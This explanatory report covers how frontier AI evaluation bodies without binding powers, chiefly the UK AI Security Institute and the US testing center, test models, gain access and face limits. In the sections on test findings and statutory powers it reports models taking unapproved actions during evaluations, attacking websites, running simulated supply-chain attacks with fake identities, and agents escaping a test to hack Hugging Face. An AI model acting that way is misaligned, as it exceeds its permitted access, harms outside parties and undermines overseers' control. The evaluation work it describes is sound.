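# How frontier AI evaluation bodies without binding authority are governed

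## What these bodies are and how they gain influence

A frontier AI evaluation body is an organisation that tests frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, built by other organisations, and reports what it finds. The British and American governments announced the first two state-run bodies in November 2023, when Britain hosted an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, and other governments have since set up their own. Private research organisations do similar work. Almost none of these bodies has binding authority, meaning the legal power to compel access to a model, order changes to it, block its release or impose a penalty. Those without it test what developers agree to show them, and others decide how to act on the findings.

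### Four kinds of body

A government institute belongs to a ministry or public agency and is publicly funded. The UK AI Security Institute sits in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its American counterpart sits in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024), an early account of the model, grouped the British, American and Japanese institutes as a "first wave". All three had technical staff inside government, a mandate confined to the safety of advanced AI, and no regulatory powers. Their core activity was testing, which fed into research, work on standards, and cooperation between governments, companies and scientists. They also differed. As of October 2024, only the British institute had published significant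 work on actual evaluations, and the Japanese one had announced that it would do no research and development of its own.

The main intergovernmental network of such institutes helps them compare methods and test jointly. It took shape at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

In a membership consortium, developers work out shared methods with universities, non-profits and other firms, so AI companies help write the tests used on their own models. NIST's consortium started in February 2024 with more than 200 organisations, including Anthropic and Microsoft.

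Private organizations such as METR and Apollo Research also test models. Araujo and colleagues write that this work took off in late 2022 and early 2023, before any government institute existed. The term "third-party evaluator" covers both public and private testers, provided they are independent of the developer.

### What a frontier evaluation involves

An evaluation measures what a model can do or how well its safeguards work. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that should stop the model from giving harmful help. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which dates from before the AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, describes how the institute's staff work. They start with a path to harm, such as one leading from a model's coding ability to an attack on critical infrastructure, and then design tests for the abilities along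 that path.

The quickest tests are automated. The model answers a large set of questions, and a second model grades the answers against specialists' rubrics. In agent evaluations, testers give the model software tools and a multi-step task, often to find a "flag" hidden in a target computer system. In expert red teaming, specialists probe the model by hand and try to get dangerous help from it. Human uplift studies are slower still. They measure what the model adds by comparing how well people do a task with the model to how well they do it with existing tools such as internet search.

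Time limits how many of these methods a tester can use, especially in pre-deployment evaluation, the testing of a model before its developer releases it. The institute expected automated tests to take a few days (one to two weeks with checks and a report), tests that need manual work to take one to two weeks, and full red teaming and uplift studies to take several weeks.

The test results depend on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show the most it can do. A low score may mean that the model lacks an ability, or that the testers have not found the prompt, tools or extra training that would bring it out. The institute conceded that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to come close to what a well-motivated attacker might achieve. A clean result is therefore weak evidence of safety, and the institute judged the science too immature for outside tests to work as certification.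 Methods have developed since then, but the admission bears on every proposal for a release gate, a rule under which an evaluation result decides whether a model may be released. Such a rule needs a pass mark, and these tests were worst at establishing that a model had passed.

Developers run tests of this kind themselves, but they have a financial interest in the results. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister at the time of the Bletchley summit, said that AI companies could not "mark their own homework". The AI Security Institute had other reasons for involving outsiders. A second team may find weaknesses that the developer's own team missed, governments get earlier warning of new capabilities, and a state tester can bring national-security expertise that private teams lack.

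### Four powers, and who holds them

Binding authority consists of four powers, and a body may hold some without the others. The power to compel access lets a body choose which model it tests and when, a choice otherwise left to the developer. The power to order changes lets it require, for example, a stronger filter. The power to block a release makes the release depend on the body's verdict. The power to penalise deters developers from defying the other three.

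The US Food and Drug Administration reviews medical devices that contain AI before their makers can market them, and it can later issue recalls, require new labelling or withdraw its authorisation. One analyst, Rost (2026), rates accountability under this regime as strong in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*. The test Rost uses, borrowed from the political scientist Mark Bovens, is whether an overseer can see what the other party does, make it justify itself, and impose consequences. An evaluation body without powers sees only what developers allow, can sometimes get them to justify themselves, and cannot impose consequences.

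A body has statutory footing when an act of parliament or congress, rather than an executive decision, establishes it and sets its duties and powers. The statute may still limit the body to an advisory role. A new minister can more easily redirect or close a body that has no statutory footing.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) surveys AI governance in jurisdictions that host no frontier developer but have influence as markets or rule-makers. These include Britain, Japan, the European Union, Kenya and Peru, but not the United States or China. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and ministry websites. They coded each provision of the relevant documents by what it requires, of whom, and with what legal force. When a completed search found nothing, they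 recorded an absence. Language models proposed much of the coding, a researcher checked every entry against the original text, and outside experts reviewed the findings for each jurisdiction.

The team found 136 provisions on evaluation or verification across sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions. Six are in binding law, and four of those require an evaluation. Only two, one article of the EU's AI Act and one of South Korea's framework act on AI, apply to the company that built the model. The paper's abstract says that no jurisdiction outside the EU binds a developer in this way, which is inconsistent with its own finding on Korea. Ninety of the 136 provisions provide for self-assessment by companies or agencies, and thirty allow assessment by an independent third party, with some overlap.

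Eleven of the jurisdictions have an evaluation body. Ten of these bodies are named safety or evaluation institutes, in Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Switzerland. None of the institutes has enforcement powers. The eleventh body, the European AI Office, does. It is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act. Schwab and colleagues count the Office as an evaluation body but not as a named institute, so they can report both that no institute has enforcement powers and that one of the eleven bodies does.

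| What Schwab and colleagues counted, as of 30 July 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Jurisdictions mapped | 20 |
| Jurisdictions with an evaluation body | 11 |
| Evaluation bodies able to act on their findings | 1 (European AI Office) |
| Provisions on evaluation or verification | 136 |
| Of these, in binding law | 6 |
| Of these six, reaching the model's developer | 2 |

The paper is a working draft, and it codes formal powers rather than conduct. A Japanese expert told the team that companies read ministry guidance as an instruction to "obey", whatever its legal form. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates gets similar results with guidance to the banks it licenses. Both kinds of guidance work because the ministry or central bank already had leverage over the firm. A testing institute has no such leverage, least of all over a developer in another country.

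Since 2024, the number and names of these bodies have changed more than their powers. That year, Araujo and colleagues listed seven jurisdictions with an institute or a similar body. Six of them are among the eleven (the United States is not), and Australia, Germany, India, South Korea and Switzerland are new. The British, American and Canadian institutes have dropped the word "safety" from their names, as has the network. The European AI Office was the only body on the 2024 list with a direct part in regulation, and it is now the only one of the eleven with enforcement powers.

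### Influence without powers

Evaluation bodies without binding authority can still influence a developer by telling it what they found. Testers usually report privately which attacks got past the safeguards, and the developer may fix the weaknesses before release. Outsiders can seldom check whether the developer fixed them, or whether it would have done so anyway, so it is hard to tell how much difference the feedback made.

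Publication reaches a wider audience by giving customers, journalists and legislators a result that the developer did not write. It can also spread methods. The British institute released Inspect, the software in which it writes its tests, for anyone to use. But some of the most important results are the hardest to publish, because evaluators handle trade secrets and a full account of how they got a model to help with a weapon would itself be dangerous.

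The British institute said from the start that its mission was to advise government. Araujo and colleagues thought it natural for institutes to measure and regulators to act on the measurements. This arrangement works where a regulator has suitable powers and wants the advice, but the 2026 mapping suggests that few such regulators exist for frontier models.

Adoption by reference is the channel that comes closest to real authority. A law, contract or standard gives force to the methods or findings of a body that has no authority of its own. METR, for example, has a contract to help the European AI Office with methods for assessing the risk that people lose control of an AI system, so a private group's techniques can inform an enforcer's decisions. Government purchasing can have the same effect. Japan's 2026 guideline on buying generative AI makes testing a condition of sale, though only for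 companies that sell to the state. Many more rules could adopt an institute's methods, because most of the provisions that Schwab and colleagues collected name a type of test without specifying the benchmark, the threshold or what counts as failure. So far the legal connections are few. None of the eleven bodies, including the European AI Office, has a named duty to watch for breaches of the prohibitions in the mapped rules.

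Convening is the softest way these bodies gain influence. Thirty jurisdictions at the Bletchley summit commissioned an international scientific report on advanced AI. The British institute ran the first edition, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired it. The report's terms ruled out policy recommendations, but a convenor can still shape the participants' common vocabulary and which risks the others treat as serious.

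### The dependence on access

Anyone can test a model once it is on sale, but testing it properly, or before release, requires access and information that only the developer can give. The AI Security Institute asked for a version of the model trained to help without refusing, the ability to switch safeguards off, the means to train the model further, and regular conversations with the engineers who know it best. It also asked for guarantees that the developer would not log the tests, since a developer that has seen the questions can prepare for them. The developer and the outside body settle such terms in an access agreement, a voluntary contract or memorandum under which the body may test the model. An embedded evaluator, an outsider with continuing access inside the company as well as to a finished model, would see more but would need the company's consent for longer.

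Companies' consent to testing has been patchy. Araujo and colleagues cite press reports from April 2024 that companies had failed to cooperate with the British institute, though the institute denied this. Schwab and colleagues report that private evaluators describe their access as inconsistent and say they get days rather than weeks for testing. The British institute estimates that a few days is enough for automated tests but too short for deeper ones.

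A body needs the goodwill of the companies it tests to get access, but it must be independent of them to be credible. Iyer (2024), in *From Safety to Innovation*, sees this conflict as the reason regulatory capture (the drift of an overseer towards the interests of the industry it oversees) is such an awkward problem for the institutes, because they cannot do their work while keeping their distance from the companies.

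A government institute does have one source of leverage. Araujo and colleagues suggest that companies grant access partly because refusing might lead to compulsory rules. They also report the worry that voluntary cooperation reduces support for regulation. If both are right, the threat of a law produces cooperation that makes the law look unnecessary, which weakens the threat. They are undecided about how to respond. Leaving regulation to other agencies keeps relations with developers good and lets the institute concentrate on measurement, but putting testers and regulators in the same body could lead to better-informed rules.

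How well a body can avoid this problem depends partly on who funds it and who appoints its head. In 2024 the British institute had about £100 million to last until 2030, and the American one had $10 million for 2024–25. A publicly funded body doesn't depend on fees from the companies it tests, but it is vulnerable to a change of minister.

Another part of governance is who sets the body's agenda, meaning the risks and models it tests, the methods it uses and what it publishes. The AI Security Institute chose which risks to study based on their potential for harm and what government could add. But a body that chooses its risks freely can still depend on companies for the models it tests.

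If the developer can veto publication and no results appear, readers cannot tell whether the evaluation found no problems or the developer suppressed its findings.

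## The UK AI Security Institute

Rishi Sunak announced the British institute on 26 October 2023 and launched it a week later at the Bletchley summit, under the name AI Safety Institute. Most of the models it wants to test come from American companies, and it has no legal power to make any of those companies cooperate.

### Place in government, money and people

Ministers created the institute by announcement, without an act of parliament, and renamed it in 2025 and moved it in 2026 the same way. It belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when the incoming prime minister, Andy Burnham, dissolved the department and put the institute into a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The institute's website is out of date and still places it in the old department. In October the institute and the Cabinet Office jointly issued a press release, *Britain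 steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (Cabinet Office, 2026). Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, oversees the institute and attends cabinet. The move gives the institute a more powerful patron, but the prime minister can also change its direction by announcement.

The institute's two directors are Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. It pays less than the private sector, but *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with drawing top technical talent into government and calls its technical staff its most critical asset.

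The government allotted the institute £240 million in 2025, and its annual budget is about £66 million, according to Reporter.gr's *«Μπλόκο» σε OpenAI και Anthropic πριν δώσουν νέα μοντέλα AI στη Βρετανία*, a Greek news report. *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, a Bloomberg report in Business Standard, calls the institute the world's best-funded government-backed AI body. The institute may also receive part of another £500 million from the Budget for testing frontier AI, for AI-powered cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 10 Downing Street's statement on Burnham's appearance before a committee of MPs on 30 November 2026, gives that total but not the institute's share.

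Members of parliament can question the institute, though not always promptly. Liam Byrne, chair of the Business and Trade Committee, complained in a letter to de Zoete (*Business and Trade Committee meeting*, 2026) that his committee had asked for a meeting in July and heard nothing definite until September, when the institute offered a date on which members would be away. He added that public institutions should not treat parliament this way.

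### Agenda-setting and the change of name

In its first year, the AI Security Institute chose its own targets within a broad remit. It looked for models likely to match or beat the best then available, using the computing power used in training as a rough guide, but acknowledged that this could miss other dangerous systems. The institute sorted the risks into four areas: misuse (chemical, biological and cyber), effects on people and society, systems that act with little human oversight, and the strength of safeguards. It hoped eventually to set capability thresholds, levels of ability that should trigger action, and to define in advance which test results would show that a model had crossed them.

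Peter Kyle, then the science secretary, announced the change from "Safety" to "Security" in the institute's name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Ten days later Kyle (2025) told the chair of the Commons science committee that the new name better reflected a focus on risks with security implications. He listed chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

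Little on that list was new. The institute had tested for weapons and cyber risks from the start, and its societal impacts team was already looking at criminal misuse by 2024. The bigger addition was a partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's science organisation. AI Now, an American research institute, pointed to this partnership and warned that using frontier models in national security work creates its own security risks.

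It is less clear what the institute dropped. GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* includes complaints that "safety" covers a broader range of concerns than "security", and a jibe from the technology site The Register that Britons could now enjoy biased, racist AI so long as they committed no terrorism or sex crimes with it. But the institute had not named bias among its priorities in 2024 either, and it has continued to research AI's effects on society. In December 2025 it found that nearly 10 per cent of UK citizens used systems such as chatbots for emotional purposes every week. One of its studies also showed that training a model for political persuasion made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive, but also less accurate. The new name seems to have changed the institute's partners and public justification more than its experiments.

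By late 2026 Downing Street was setting some of the institute's agenda directly. Burnham wants an international accord on AI when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. He assigned the institute to publish details of new international standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami, and offered its expertise to other countries. The institute already coordinates the international network of institutes. These duties draw on the same staff as its testing work.

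### A pre-deployment evaluation, step by step

GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026, is a useful example of the institute's work. Where steps are missing from the example, this section draws on the institute's general description of its methods.

The process starts with a voluntary agreement. By February 2026 the institute had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release. De Zoete told a parliamentary committee that OpenAI had provided GPT-6 Astra before its launch, in a letter quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. The institute ran at least one of its tests on the model without its safeguards, because a refusal can hide what a model is able to do.

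The institute then tests in tiers, starting with automated tests. If these show a relevant jump in ability, staff add manual attacks and some expert red teaming. The largest jumps call for full red teaming and sometimes studies with human participants. The first tier is the weak point, because nothing triggers the deeper work if the automated tests miss an ability. The institute listed this among its open scientific questions.

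Elicitation takes much of the effort. Staff rewrite the instructions, adjust the settings that control how predictable the model's output is, train the model further on similar material, try to break its safeguards, and build software that lets it use tools. They do this tuning on one set of tasks and score the model on another, because practice on the scored tasks would inflate the result. To interpret a score, they compare it with the scores of other models or of people, either experts or novices depending on the attacker they have in mind. According to the regulatory news service MLex, the institute warned in August 2026 that cheaper evaluations could lead developers and policymakers to underestimate models and so distort release decisions.

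The institute then gives the developer its findings and may recommend changes. The developer decides whether to make them and whether to delay the launch.

Publication is the last step, if it happens at all. The results on GPT-6 Astra reached the press at the end of September, after the model's release. The public often does not learn that a test took place. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute the same early access to their latest models as Google DeepMind had given to Gemini 3. Narayan replied that the government does not give a running commentary on the models being tested, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a republished record of the exchange.

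The institute does not explain in its account of its methods whether a developer can see draft findings, remove trade secrets from them or stop publication. Its reports on GPT-6 Astra were unflattering to OpenAI, so OpenAI either had no veto over them or chose not to use one, but the reports do not show what the agreements allow.

### What the tests found

The institute had tested more than 30 models by October 2025, Narayan told parliament (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). That December, the institute reported that AI systems were outperforming PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge and helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work they previously could not do.

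The institute's cyber results have changed fastest. One test is a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network, which a model must complete from beginning to end. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, a later saved version of the same model succeeded in 6 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to give a precise success rate, but even one success shows that the model can complete the attack.

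By the end of the year the institute needed harder tests. It had spent five months designing, building and securing one called Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company with sensitive research. GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra both solved it, as AFP reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours without human help. The network had no human defenders, so the result doesn't show that the model could breach a well-guarded company's network. But the institute described the result as the minimum the models can do, because they had done original security research of a kind it had not seen before.

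Two other reports covered actions that models took without being asked. In August 2026 the institute reported that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unapproved actions on the internet during evaluations, including attacking websites and trying to insert malicious code. The September report on GPT-6 Astra covered similar conduct inside a simulation. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the model created fake identities and pushed malicious code into imitation open-source software projects, but touched no real systems. Both reports matter for the institute's own work because it needs to contain its tests if a model will attack outside targets during them.

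*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) summarizes the institute's concerns. Reuters quoted the letter in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, published in The Straits Times. The directors wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems. They also thought, while stressing their uncertainty, that AI may outpace people's ability to supervise and restrain it if nothing changes.

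### What followed from the findings

The government claims that the institute has a large effect on developers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing the science department's annual report, write that pre-deployment testing has identified dozens of vulnerabilities. Narayan told parliament in March 2026 that the institute had found a large number (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Neither statement shows how many of them developers fixed. A February 2026 press report went further. It said the institute had found several serious weaknesses that could have helped someone make biological weapons, and that these were gone before the model's launch.

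Developers' statements are better evidence, because a company has less reason to credit outsiders for a fix. Anthropic wrote in September 2025 that an attack discovered by British and American government testers had led it to restructure its safeguards. The change is documented, but only by Anthropic. None of this is evidence that the institute's findings have stopped or delayed a release.

Its influence on other testers is easier to see. Several national institutes and independent evaluators, some of them American, now use its Inspect software.

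Ministers have also listened to the institute. In April, a week after Anthropic announced Mythos, two ministers warned companies that AI models were becoming capable of attacks that once required rare skills (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026, *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats*). The November letter had a more visible effect. Burnham read its conclusion aloud to a committee of MPs, had the institute publish it that afternoon, and announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. A cyberattack the week before was also a cause. It had forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline, and Burnham said there was evidence that AI had assisted it. Tom Ough, a commentator quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, thought it had taken both the attack and the letter to get the prime minister "truly exercised".

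### The 2026 dispute over American models

According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that the institute was one of only a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release. US policy was already turning against this kind of access. An executive order had set up a voluntary scheme to give the US government access to certain models before any other "trusted partner", with a classified threshold for which models were covered. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that ten days after the order, the administration issued a directive restricting access to Anthropic's models. Bloomberg said the directive effectively blocked the company from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

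On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first giving it to the institute. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the Financial Times reported that this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch, and that comparable American organisations had received the model. British officials feared that other American companies would follow. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) described a fear in Britain that only the US government would review frontier models, under a security framework that the Trump administration had declined to publish.

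Anthropic gave only a partial explanation. It wrote in its launch announcement that the model was available only to a set of US organisations and that the company was coordinating with the US government to widen access to partners at home and abroad, according to Enikos.gr's Greek article *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*. De Zoete acknowledged the gap in his letter to the parliamentary committee but played it down, writing that the institute still tested a range of models representing "industry-wide capability jumps", including GPT-6 Astra.

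On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had sought a wider restriction, asking OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until US agencies had tested them. A senior American official explained, "they’re American companies and this has been our policy with every new frontier model". The administration wanted to secure American systems before its allies saw the models. Two days before the report, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that the institute would not get to test the companies' new models. Neither company replied to his questions.

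The evidence for the request is good, since an American official defended it to Politico and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg. The evidence on compliance is weaker. Politico's example of Anthropic apparently complying was Mythos 5.1, which the company had withheld more than three weeks before the story appeared, and OpenAI declined to comment. British ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely. The official also described a policy for "every" new model, which has to be reconciled with the institute's early access to GPT-6 Astra. Perhaps the Americans had tested that model first.

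As reported, the request made the institute wait for the US review to finish but did not bar it from testing. In practice, the wait can prevent testing before release, because even the institute's quickest tests take time. If the US review ends shortly before launch, the institute ends up testing a model that is already on sale.

The timing embarrassed Burnham, who was at the United Nations that week presenting Britain as an "honest broker" on AI and the institute as a leader in international oversight. That same week, Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme". The British government responded that the institute continued to work closely with the US government and both companies.

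The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its decision and that developers could again give Britain early access. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters article in The Straits Times, repeated the report without confirmation from the White House or the companies. The interruption had lasted 17 days by Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count, and it ended as Washington was becoming stricter with developers. Two days before the Telegraph's report, Trump's new AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents involving their models.

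Narayan gave the first official confirmation on 12 October, when he told an audience in London that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Google was not among the companies named in the reported request, so his example did not show that OpenAI and Anthropic had resumed. The December results on GPT-6.2 Astra show that the institute has since had access to a newer OpenAI model. Anthropic's position is less clear because Narayan did not list every model under test. Asked how secure the arrangement was, he said that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

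Before this episode, discussion of the institute's weakness had focused on whether companies would cooperate. In September 2026, a company willing to share a model could still have reason not to, because its own government had asked it to wait.

### The case for and against statutory powers

Both Conservative and Labour governments have raised the prospect of legislation. The Sunak government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* made the case for future targeted, binding requirements on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. The Labour government that followed promised a bill on frontier AI. In March 2025 an MP asked about giving the institute regulatory powers, including oversight of frontier models and enforcement. The junior minister Feryal Clark replied that the government was clear in its ambition to legislate so that the country could safely realise the benefits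 of the most powerful systems (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

Ministers soon stopped mentioning this ambition in their answers. When another MP asked in July whether the institute would get statutory powers, Clark said that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. Baroness Lloyd of Effra gave a similar answer in October to a question about binding regulatory functions. Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) records both answers. Under this approach, a financial regulator would, for instance, oversee a bank's use of a model. But this doesn't cover models before their release, when the institute does most of its work, because nobody is using them yet.

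Pressure to legislate returned in September 2026, after OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face. Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient or whether the government was considering statutory requirements (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Later that month, parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator.

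Narayan promised on 12 October to legislate "wherever necessary". The concrete proposals were amendments to a cyber security bill already before parliament, including ways to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo, UK policy lead at the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, said in IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers. She pointed out that even incident reporting might apply only to operators of essential services that are attacked, and not to the company whose model carried out the attack. Burnham's statement seven weeks later added none of these. He wants independent experts to be able to check how developers manage risk, but he asked the companies to cooperate and offered them the AI Security Institute's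 help.

Supporters of statutory powers can cite Mythos 5.1 to argue that, under a voluntary system, a developer may withhold the model that most needs testing. A legal duty would apply to companies whether or not they cooperate. Supporters can also draw a democratic argument from Narayan's own October speech, in which he said that if the British state cannot meaningfully control the technologies the country depends on, neither can the people it represents.

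The usual objection to compulsion is that it would reduce cooperation. A company under a legal duty might hand over only what the statute lists, and engineers who now talk freely to testers might speak through lawyers. This objection is serious because the institute depends on help that is hard to require by law, such as a developer's advice on getting the best out of its model. But it is a prediction, and the voluntary system has not reliably produced cooperation either. The law could also leave the current agreements in place and add only a minimum, such as a right for the institute to receive any model before its release in Britain, with companies still free to do more.

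Jurisdiction is the harder problem. Parliament can set conditions for selling a model in Britain, but it cannot order the White House to let an American company share one. If the two governments disagreed, the company would have to break British law, defy Washington or keep the model out of Britain. The British market may not be large enough to persuade it to defy Washington. A statute would therefore protect the institute better against a reluctant company than against a repeat of September 2026. There is also a commercial objection. Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, warned against "heavy-handed regulation that stifles UK competitiveness".

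The case also depends on which power parliament would grant. The institute judged early on that evaluations were too immature to certify a model as safe. That is a strong reason not to let it block releases, but it is no reason to deny it a right of access, since evaluators with immature methods need, if anything, more time with the model.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose making the institute less dependent on early access by having it help set requirements for British firms that test AI for critical infrastructure. The UK Accreditation Service could then certify firms that met them. This would be adoption by reference, with government buyers giving weight to the institute's standards. Ministers would need to widen the institute's mandate. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also suggest research on verifying what AI systems do, in partnership with ARIA, the state agency for high-risk research. That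 partnership would raise a question of independence. In the same September letter, Onwurah objected that ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, was to keep his post while taking a global lobbying role at Anthropic, whose models the institute tests.

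## The US government's AI testing center

Most frontier developers are American, so the US center, unlike the British institute, doesn't depend on companies that answer to another government. Its difficulties have come from its own government. In 2026 the White House forced out one director after four days and told the center to stop publishing its assessments of models. By November, according to two former officials, it had asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office.

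### Three names for one office

President Biden's executive order on AI led NIST to set up the center's first version, the AI Safety Institute, in 2023. Elizabeth Kelly, an economic policy adviser in Biden's White House, was its first director, according to Longterm Wiki. Her staff were to develop ways of measuring AI risks, evaluate models and write safety guidelines.

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 but kept the institute. That June his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which NIST (2025) described as industry's primary point of contact in government for testing commercial AI systems. The Commerce Department presented the change as a break with the past. In a statement quoted in ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*, it criticized censorship and regulation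 "under the guise of national security", but national security remained the center's main reason for testing.

A 2026 executive order told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The order led to the center's third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which was in use by October. The first sentence of the center's mandate is the same as in 2025, except that "SI" has replaced "AI".

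| Name | In use from | Heads | Main testing work |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Institute | 2023 | Elizabeth Kelly, first director | Safety of advanced models |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation | June 2025 | Collin Burns (April 2026), Chris Fall (until July 2026), then Arvind Raman, acting | National-security risks of American models; foreign models |
| Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence | Autumn 2026 | Arvind Raman, acting | As before |

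The center's mandate, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyber-attacks and biological and chemical weapons. The center must also assess the AI systems of America's adversaries, including how widely other countries use them and whether they contain backdoors (hidden functions that an attacker could trigger).

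The center must also resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments and help ensure American dominance of international standards, neither of which has much to do with measurement. These duties give it a stake in how American and Chinese models compare, so outsiders need to see how it compares them.

The executive branch decides all of this. In late 2025 the center was recruiting experts to help it "deliver on America's AI Action Plan", the White House's July 2025 strategy, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. The center has never been as free to choose which risks to work on as the British institute was in its first year.

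### Access agreements

The center signed its first access agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*. Soon after, it ran joint pre-deployment evaluations with UK AISI, first of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude and then of OpenAI's o1. UK AISI published the o1 results in December 2024.

The center later renegotiated both agreements, and in May 2026 it announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it claimed to have completed more than 40 evaluations. It has published only a small share of them, so outsiders cannot verify the total. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes the company's agreement as combining national security evaluations with joint research on testing methods.

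Developers often give the center models with reduced safeguards. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), staff measured the abilities of three American models using versions without system-level safeguards, the separate filters that block dangerous requests. These versions kept the refusals that developers had trained into the models, so the scores may understate what an attacker could get from a model after removing those refusals.

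Some of the work involves classified information. For example, testers may need to know how a weapon works to judge whether a model's advice about it is correct. The center's staff are not specialists in every such field, so in November 2024 the institute set up an interagency group called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which brings in specialists from the defence, energy, homeland security and health departments. The current mandate puts the center in charge of unclassified evaluations only, so another agency could lead the classified ones.

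The clearest evidence that this private testing has changed anything comes from OpenAI. The company told CyberScoop that work with NIST had uncovered two new vulnerabilities in its agent, a version of its model that can operate a computer. OpenAI's engineers had thought the flaws "useless" to an attacker because other protections stood in the way. Researchers then combined the flaws with a known method of hijacking AI agents, which would have let an attacker take control of the systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they were logged in. OpenAI had little reason to invent this account, since it shows that its own engineers were wrong.

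The center can also influence developers through government purchasing. According to NIST, the center has signed a memorandum with the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, to support evaluations when agencies procure AI. This is a modest form of adoption by reference. A developer could lose a federal customer because of a poor result, but the result could not keep the model off the market.

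### Public reports on Chinese models

Most of what the center has published about particular models concerns Chinese ones. These are open-weight models, meaning their developers release the numerical parameters for anyone to download and run. The center can test such a model without an access agreement and publish a critical report without worrying about losing access to the next one.

The series began in 2025 with NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, which concluded that models from the developer DeepSeek lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption, and criticised their censorship. That November the center tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, which NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* ranked as the most capable Chinese model at its release. In April 2026 the center put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind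 the frontier, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*.

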